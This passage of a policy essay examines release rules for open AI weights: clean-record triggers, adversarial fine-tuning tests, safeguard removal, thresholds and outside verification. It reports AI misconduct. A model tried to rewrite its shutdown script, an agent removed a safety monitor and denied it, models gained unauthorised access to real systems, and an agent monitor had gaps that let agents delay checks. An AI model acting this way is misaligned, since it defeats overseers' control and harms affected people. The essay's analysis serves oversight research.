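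The answer depends heavily on the starting belief, and a developer that wants to publish can choose one that favours publication. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the starting belief has an especially strong effect when there are few or no failures. It proposes stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, and then assuming the worst case consistent with them.

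### Rare catastrophes

A clean record provides the least evidence about the dangers that matter most, such as rare catastrophes. Suppose a model would contribute to one catastrophe a century. It would get through 180 days without one 99.5% of the time, so a developer that initially saw a 10% chance of this danger would still put it at almost 10% afterwards. Bringing the upper bound on the rate down to one catastrophe a century would take about 300 years without one, even with perfect detection. In the earlier formula for the value of waiting, *q*, the chance that the wait exposes the danger, would be only 0.005.

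Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that even extensive operating experience can't distinguish a system with no faults from one whose faults cause failures very rarely. A clean-record trigger is therefore better suited to harms that would show up within months, such as spam or common kinds of fraud, than to engineered pathogens.

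Developers can learn somewhat more by studying near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of a set of requests would draw out a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew. Using 900 requests, the researchers could forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

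This method could help a developer predict a failure before any user runs into it. But it assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test and that attackers don't adapt. The developer would also still have to judge how much damage someone could do with the harmful answers it predicts.

### What hosted use can and cannot show

The main limitation of a clean record is that it comes from hosted use, with filters, account controls and refusals in place, while anyone with the open weights can run the model without them.

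Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates the problem. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and influence campaigns. The operators used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved distillation, used the more capable Fable and Mythos-class models. Anthropic notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

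Under a careless clean-record rule, then, Anthropic's most capable models would have come closest to qualifying for release. Claude Fable 5 had been public for only about twelve weeks by the end of August. Even if Anthropic had caught every incident, a clean record that short would still have been consistent with about 13 incidents a year. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so a model's absence from them doesn't mean that nobody misused it.

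A bad record is more informative than a clean one. If people do serious harm with a model despite its safeguards, they could usually do at least as much with the weights. The main exceptions are failures of the hosting service, such as a breach that exposes customers' data. A developer can therefore treat incidents as a reason to keep the weights private without accepting a lack of incidents as sufficient reason to publish them.

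Hosted use is also good evidence of what misusers want. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move between computers in a victim's network. Requests can also reveal interest in rarer dangers. The news outlet WDBO reports that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

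A host can sometimes watch an attack develop. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

Users can also reveal abilities that testers missed or underestimated. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers built software that let Claude scan networks, exploit flaws and move between systems with little human direction. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its software for linking the steps set it apart, and testers of altered weights could use similar software in their tests.

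But a host often sees only a small part of what its users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes one influence operation from Russia and another from Iran. The Russian operators used VPNs to disguise their location and get around OpenAI's block on their country. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create the campaign's content.

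Records of hosted use also leave out people who stay away because the developer is watching. A criminal who expects a ban, or a state agency that doesn't want an American company to read its plans, may wait for weights to run privately. Publishing the weights would give these people access for the first time, and the developer can't estimate their number from its logs.

### Ways to keep a record clean

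The easiest way for a developer to record fewer incidents is to look for fewer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company began by investigating AI-generated social media posts and found a much broader operation, which included a fake research institute and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty". If OpenAI had stopped at the posts, it would have recorded a minor case.

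A developer that improves its monitoring can make its record look worse. In Anthropic's data, the share of banned accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers became more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Under a clean-record trigger, a developer that wanted to open the weights would have a reason to put off improving its monitoring and to stop publishing misuse reports.

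A developer could also define incidents narrowly. Anthropic links several groups of accounts to the criminal collective ShinyHunters and treats them as one operation. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A developer could count this break-in as 200 incidents, as one, or as none if it decided that the attackers would have succeeded without AI. The definition must also cover the developer's own use. OpenAI's internal research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, but a rule limited to customers' use would not count it.

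A host can also avoid incidents by restricting access. The roughly 50 organisations that first received Claude Mythos Preview had good reasons not to misuse it, so 180 days without an incident among them would be weak evidence of how the public would use it. Tighter filters also improve the record without making the weights any less dangerous. If the host diverts risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Fable 5, the withheld model never handles them.

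As with a fixed period, a developer that does not want to publish can put off release indefinitely by restarting the count with each update. It could reasonably defend this by citing *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which holds that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the tests used the same version of the software. A developer that wanted to publish early could instead add together incident-free periods from several versions.

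Restarting the count after each incident has a less obvious flaw, because the developer can keep trying until a long enough quiet period occurs by chance. Suppose a model causes six serious incidents a year, at random times. If the developer detects them all, it will wait about three years on average for 180 days in a row without a detected incident. If it detects only one in five, the average wait is about eight months. The model would then qualify for release without having become any safer.

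### Minimum terms

A clean-record trigger needs at least four terms, each of which the developer should fix before hosted access begins.

The rule should set a minimum number of days and a minimum amount of use in the areas that led the developer to withhold the model. If the worry is hacking, requests for recipes shouldn't count towards that minimum, however many there are. Requests should count only if they reach the withheld model, and only after anyone can buy access without individual approval. The developer also needs to wait a little after the minimum period ends, because it may discover incidents late. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

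To estimate the detection rate, testers should regularly stage misuse through ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team. The developer should use the low end of the estimate. Without an estimate, it can't calculate a bound, and the quiet period shouldn't count. Outside reviewers would need enough access to check the tests.

The definition of an incident should list the kinds of harm that count, set a threshold for each and explain how to count one operation with many accounts or victims. It should cover internal use and attempts that the safeguards stopped. A blocked request to write an exploit shows only that someone wanted one. To learn what that person could have done with open weights, the developer could run a sample of blocked requests, in a secure setting, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If that version gives serious help, the attempt should count as an incident.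 Tightening the filters would then do much less to produce a clean record, though the test still wouldn't cover people who avoid hosted models.

If the developer changes the model's weights, the new version should start its own clean period, while the old version keeps its record. The developer may publish only a version that has completed the period. Changing the filters needn't restart the period if the record includes blocked attempts.

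After an incident, the developer should keep the whole record and extend the period instead of restarting it. With one incident, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. To match the bound from 180 quiet days, a developer would need about 285 days in total after one incident and about 378 after two. Each new check of the record still gives the developer another chance to pass by luck, so the rule should also limit the number of extensions. If an incident reveals a danger so severe that one repetition would be unacceptable, no number of quiet days afterwards should be enough to justify releasing the weights.

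## Testing the weights with their safeguards removed

Under an evidence-based trigger, the developer modifies the model as a capable misuser could after downloading it, then tests it. The developer publishes the weights only if the result stays below a stated threshold.

The developer first specifies an attacker's skill, money and computing power. Its staff then play that attacker by training the model to stop refusing, training it further in the dangerous field, and giving it tools such as a web browser. Finally, they measure how well the altered model does at the steps that hold back real attackers.

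### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is the first major case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

The OpenAI researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could retrain a model of this kind but not build one from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and preserved its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking, on 264 competition challenges. They left out AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third category of severe risk, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that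 area.

Testers had to remove the model's refusals to measure what it could do in biology. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of two questions, one of which was whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It also did worse than o3 at hacking, where the extra training barely helped.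 No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

The other question was whether releasing the weights would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The altered gpt-oss generally outscored DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but on most tests at least one of them came close. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned these other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add.

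OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to check its methods and results rather than repeat the training, which it says would have taken too many resources. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, for example by adding training data on protocol errors. METR (2025) could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

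OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High capability level, and the company published the weights. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests.

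### Practice since gpt-oss

By 2026 more developers were testing this way, though they simulated different attackers. In July, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, described tests of its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained away the models' refusals and reported that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. But the company describes training the models only to comply, with no further training in biology or hacking, so its simulated attacker was probably weaker than OpenAI's.

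Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it opened the weights in August. In the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November, Tse and colleagues go further and call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Zhang proposes attacker profiles for an earlier step, setting out the assumptions about the attacker, which developers often leave implicit.

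DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for hosted access and open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

| Rating | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before opening the weights |
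|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below critical thresholds, and the committee's approval |

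In a test by Concordia AI shortly before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. ChinaTechNews describes the policy's tests as removing external guardrails, such as the filters on DeepSeek's servers. But an attacker can also retrain the weights, so a test that only switches off filters would underestimate the danger.

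### Safeguards that resist removal

Safeguards so far mostly don't survive an attacker's retraining. If they did, developers could test a model with its safeguards on. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says current defences fail after dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights).

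"Unlearning" methods try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. The best of them withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Tse and colleagues cite some that broke after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, apparently because unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. Even erasing the knowledge would not prove that a model resists tampering, as the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead strengthens the simulated attacks that a model faces during training.

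Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable. Studies cited by Tse and colleagues found that filtered models resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool. Light filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar model without that reduction.

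FAR.AI's researchers use the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model with intact safeguards and the same model without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers tools to measure it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap in dangerous abilities widens as models grow. A release test can therefore count a safeguard only if it withstands the attacker the developer has described. A defence that lasts several hundred steps may stop a hobbyist, but it would hardly slow the attacker with a seven-figure budget in OpenAI's test.

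### Absolute ability or added risk

A threshold can limit what the altered model can do, or how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools. OpenAI used an absolute threshold when it asked whether the altered model reached High capability, and it measured added risk by comparing the model with other open models.

Tse and colleagues argue that the absolute threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If the weights were open, 200 people might try and nothing would stop them. Twenty times as many attempts would get through, so each would have to do a twentieth of the harm to keep total harm the same.

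The two kinds of threshold can give opposite answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged that the original Muse Spark, without safeguards, probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology. The report also compares it with three unnamed open models on the steps that usually hold back weapon makers:

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
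| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

An absolute threshold set at "high risk" would have kept these weights closed. Under a threshold for added risk, the model could have passed on biological threats and operational execution but might have failed on chemical threats, where it led by 13 points. These scores come from the model without an attacker's retraining, so they don't establish how much risk its weights would have added. Meta reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 had also reached "high risk" before safeguards. In October, Meta opened the weights of a version of Spark 1.2 after extra safety training, so it is important to know how that model performs once someone has removed the training.

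If people can already download an equally dangerous model, an absolute threshold denies the new one to legitimate users and does little to stop attackers. A threshold for added risk allows the ratchet described earlier. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider both. DeepSeek's L1 rating also allows the ratchet, because a model slightly weaker than a dangerous open one needs only standard procedures.

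### When a result expires

If testers repeat a test a year later with the same weights, training, tools and questions, the score will be the same apart from chance. But the world around the model will have changed, which can change what the score means or make a new test necessary.

| What changes | Tested ability | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a stronger open model | Stays the same | Falls |
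| Defenders deploy better protection | Stays the same | Usually falls |
| Attackers get better tools or training methods | Rises | Rises, unless existing open models gain as much |

SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available, and generally found gpt-oss better. Before OpenAI finished testing, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology. The new models strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, though gpt-oss itself had become no better or worse.

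A failing test result can therefore become acceptable later, a point Thinking Machines makes about models that developers withhold today. Under a fixed limit on ability, however, a model that fails will keep failing unless the developer alters the model or raises the limit, because better tools can only increase what attackers get out of the same weights. Improved defences can justify raising the limit, and Tse and colleagues allow for this by making the threshold depend on society's resilience.

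A passing result can also go out of date. Suppose an altered model scores 40 against a limit of 50, and better tools raise its score by one point a month. The score will reach the limit in ten months, so a developer that publishes a year after the test without repeating it will release a model that is already over the limit. Publishing on the day of the test only postpones the problem, because the score will still pass the limit in the eleventh month and nobody can recall the weights. The safety margin therefore has to cover the improvement the developer expects for as long as attackers might find the model useful.

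The effect of giving a model tools is hard to predict. Web browsing substantially improved biology results in OpenAI's earlier work but did almost nothing for hacking, where the altered gpt-oss didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of its failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon on a promising approach. Later software that keeps an agent on task might correct some of these weaknesses without changing the weights.

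### Weak attackers and movable thresholds

A developer that wants to publish can make the test easier to pass by simulating a weak attacker, such as one that removes the refusals but adds no new skills, or one that uses little data and simple tools. Wallace and colleagues assumed a large budget, but they list small training sets and basic tools among the limits of their work. METR notes that OpenAI's definition of the attacker also excluded better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published the new weights for others to build on.

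The choice of fields also matters. OpenAI did its adversarial training only for biology and hacking, while DeepSeek's policy also covers manipulation and loss of control. A developer can leave out a field in good faith because the model seems weak there, but it should have to publish the evidence of that weakness.

Thresholds are the easiest part of a test to adjust after the results are in, particularly if nobody outside the company has seen them. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them.

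The model card shows how much can depend on the choice of threshold. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the level of the 80th-percentile expert, but none scored above 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold on another biology test, and every model would have exceeded that standard on the laboratory test. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI moved a threshold, though this isn't evidence that it did.

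Even a published threshold must specify which version of the model to test. The research paper reports that the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on that laboratory test, while the model card, which used the release version, reports a higher score for o3. A rule that gpt-oss must not beat o3 on any test would have produced a different result for each version.

METR suggests publishing thresholds and keeping them unchanged from one model to the next. If new tests make that impractical, the developer could show any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before running the affected tests. The threshold also has to allow for chance. OpenAI's other biology test compares models with experts on 52 questions and has an expert threshold of 36.4%. A model that attempted each question once would have to score roughly 25% or less to show with 95% confidence that its true ability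 was below the threshold.

As models improve, more tests may end without a clear answer. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive tests. A release rule therefore has to cover inconclusive results. Counting them as failures is safer because publication is irreversible, though some harmless models would then stay closed.

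## What an outside checker needs to see

A developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to check its own release rule: the withheld weights, the usage logs, the test results and the record of when each version ran. An outside checker can confirm only what the developer shows them or what is publicly visible.

The developer also has to make a claim that someone can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is ahead of the science, because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra was writing about loss of control, but release rules have the same problem. Anyone can check a developer's claim that it published the weights on 27 July, but nobody can refute its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable unless it named the test, the threshold and the model version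 beforehand.

The table sets out what a verifier needs under each rule, with rough costs.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Cost of the check | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | A dated public record of the starting event, and the published files; internal deployment records if the clock starts before the announcement | Minutes with a public starting date, days with an internal one | Whether staff used the model before the records begin |
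| Successor trigger | Version histories, prices and access terms for both models, and their results on the agreed tests | Days to weeks, mostly through ordinary hosted access | Whether the developer keeps a stronger model in-house |
| Catch-up trigger | The withheld model without safeguards, the open model, fresh questions, and the tools and token limits for each | About a month, and another for a repeat | Whether better elicitation would have widened the gap |
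| Clean-record trigger | Usage logs, all incident files including dismissed ones, records of monitoring outages, and results of staged misuse | Weeks of inspection, plus staged misuse throughout the period | Misuse that nobody noticed, and the plans of people who avoid hosted models |
| Evidence-based trigger | The weights, the simulated attacker's training data and settings, every raw answer with its score, and thresholds dated before the tests | Weeks to review; up to the simulated attacker's full budget to repeat | What a richer attacker, or one with later tools, could draw out |

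Developers have already given outsiders some of this. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents are probably the hardest of these to slant, since staff wrote them before METR asked anything. METR cautioned that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

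### What inside access showed METR

Two METR reviews from October 2026 give an idea of how much a verifier learns from access, though neither concerned a weight release. One was about how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and the other was about the risk that Anthropic's models act against the company's intentions.

Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, spent three weeks inside OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to the company's code, its internal documentation and the monitor's prompts and settings, and their interviews with about a dozen staff. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the two researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring.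 For internal agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%.

The 99.2% figure overstates how much Codex traffic the monitor checked. The monitor skipped the steps in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unchecked from May to July. It therefore checked only about 89% of Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.90). If misbehaviour was as common in the unchecked traffic as elsewhere, even a monitor that recognised every case it checked would have caught only about 89%. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could put off a check indefinitely by continuing to work. The researchers could not establish whether any agent had done so.

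This monitor looks for misaligned agents, while a clean-record rule is mostly about customers' misuse. But in both cases the verifier needs to know how much traffic the monitoring covers and what it misses. OpenAI's staff already knew about the memory problem when the researchers arrived, so interviewing staff may be as useful as reading code.

A verifier needs the right to come back. Rein and Kaufman assessed the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't evaluated the repairs. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) was initially planned as two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the first set of data had gaps.

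For the other October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) needed much less access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A verifier who reads only incident counts and summaries could easily be too optimistic in the same way.

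METR got much wider access for a follow-up in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer and a verifier can therefore agree on the level of risk but disagree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and under an evidence-based trigger the threshold determines whether the weights are released.

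### Searching the logs

Nobody can read all the logs of a popular model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while collecting files for METR, the company found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

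Reading all 9.2 million logs at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years, so a verifier has to test the search method instead. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, but with only four cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%. The four incidents were also similar, because the same outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. A verifier could plant 50 invented incidents of different kinds in the logs and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 50, the low end of the estimate rises to 94%.

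The verifier also needs to know when the monitoring was working. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed it had overlooked a gap in a classifier (an automatic filter that flags dangerous requests) for eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. A 180-day clean record could fall entirely within a gap that long.

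If the rule covers the developer's own use of the model, the model may interfere with the evidence. Constantin mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing it. METR argues in an October post, listed on its *Updates* page, that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. At a minimum, the logs should go to storage that the model can add to but can't edit.

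### Matching the published files to the tested ones

The verifier's work is wasted if the developer publishes different weights. A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint mentioned earlier, can rule this out. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can publish it months before releasing them.

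The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer finishes all training, converts the model to the format it will publish, and calculates a hash for every file, including the settings needed to run the model. It publishes the list with a date.
2. The verifier recalculates the hashes on the testing machine just before the tests and again afterwards.
3. The testers make any altered version, such as one without refusals, from those same files, and the verifier watches or keeps a full record.
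4. On release day, anyone who downloads the files can compare their hashes with the list.

Hashing the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take only 26 minutes at one gigabyte a second. The weights have to be in their final format before they are hashed, because compressing them changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically.

Customers can't use a published hash of the weight files to check whether the hosted model ran on those files, because they see only the model's answers. An outside checker could inspect the files on the developer's servers, or could save the hosted model's answers to a set of prompts, along with the probabilities behind them, and run the same prompts on the published weights later. If the weights are the same, the two sets of results should agree apart from small rounding differences between chips.

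After any later safety training, such as Meta's for Muse Spark Open, the weights no longer match the hash and the old test results don't automatically apply. The verifier then has to decide how much to retest.

The new tests can be shorter than the first ones if the verifier still has the old version. The testers remove the added safety training, as an attacker would, and give both versions the same dangerous tasks. If the new version is no more capable than the old one, within a margin set in advance, the earlier results remain a reasonable guide. If it is more capable, or the comparison is inconclusive, the testers have to repeat the full tests. A developer can avoid retesting by finishing safety training before the first tests begin.

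Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and weight watermarks that survive some modification. These could support a developer's claim that the published model is a retrained copy of the tested one. But someone can defeat both with some effort, and knowing a model's ancestry doesn't tell a checker what the retraining added.

### Keeping weights, user data and test questions private

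Developers usually protect the weights by bringing the verifier to them. At OpenAI the two researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, on company hardware and in company offices, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (in Japanese).

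Sending the weights to the verifier would give thieves a second target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses.

A verifier can review monitoring on the developer's hardware, but running a catch-up test there would expose the test's private questions. A secure room could protect both the developer's weights and the verifier's questions. The developer's staff would load the weights onto the verifier's machines, which have no network connection, and leave. The verifier would then load the questions and run the tests. Both sides would inspect the file of scores before it leaves the room, then watch someone wipe the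 drives. The hardware would be the main expense, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for a model the size of K3.

Disconnecting the machines also protects outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. However, offline tests are less realistic, and web browsing can matter a great deal in biology. Testers would need to save relevant papers and databases onto the machines or risk underestimating the model.

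When the record shows no incidents, the verifier can measure the developer's detection rate by staging misuse through the verifier's own accounts, without reading anyone else's conversations. The main expense is running enough attempts. If the developer catches 20% of them, going from 20 attempts to 100 raises the low end of the estimated detection rate from 7% to about 14%, which halves the upper bound on undetected incidents.

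Incident files are more sensitive, so the developer can replace names and account details with codes before the verifier sees them. But the verifier should choose the files, at random, from a complete list that includes dismissed cases. If the developer publishes a hash of that list each month, it can't delete a case later without being detected.

Some test questions would help someone build a weapon, so the verifier can't publish them. It can publish the number of questions, the fields they cover, the scoring method and the totals. It can also publish a hash of the question set before the tests, so that a second reviewer with permission to read the questions can confirm that nobody swapped them after seeing the results. For short texts, the verifier should add a long random string before hashing, so that an outsider can't guess a question and use the hash to confirm the guess.

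### What the developer may cut from the report

Developers usually get a chance to edit the findings before the public sees them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

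Redaction went much further in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

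Those terms would suit a release rule if they also barred the developer from redacting the hashes of the tested files, the tests and thresholds, the result, what access the verifier asked for but didn't get, and any conflict between the result and the developer's own account. The developer could still redact trade secrets, users' details and anything that would help an attacker. If a redaction removes the main evidence for the result, a second verifier could read the full version and publish whether it agrees.

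## Who could do the checking

A developer's own board, a private evaluator, a government institute or a regulator could do the checking, but none has all four things the job requires: access to the withheld weights, the skill to test them, independence from anyone who gains or loses by the release, and the power to stop it.

| Candidate | Access before release | Competence | Independence | Power to stop a release |
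|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Can ask for anything, but mostly sees what managers prepare | Few directors can test a model | The company pays them | Complete, if the company grants it |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | High, but with few staff | Depend on developers for access and often for fees | None |
| Government institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to | High, especially in cyber | Need no fees from developers, but governments may favour their own firms | None |
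| European Commission | A legal right to documents and, in some cases, to the model | Can appoint outside experts | No ties to the developer, but open to political pressure | Can order a model off the EU market |

### Meta's board

Meta has offered the most prominent plan for a company board to do the checking. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg argues that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Under his plan, Meta's "independent board of directors" would have to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and would check each new model against them.

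The wording points to Meta's existing corporate directors, not a new outside body. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Patience (2026) also reads it as giving authority to the company's independent directors. Zuckerberg doesn't name them or say whether he, who is also a director, would vote. The directors are separate from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on content moderation. The Oversight Board published its own open letter in October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

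If the reviewers are Meta's ordinary directors, Meta pays them and its shareholders elect them. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies had about 56.1% of the votes on 20 October. They approved a new class of shares that day by written consent, without needing anyone else's vote. The same majority can elect the directors, so the chief executive can replace the board that reviews his releases.

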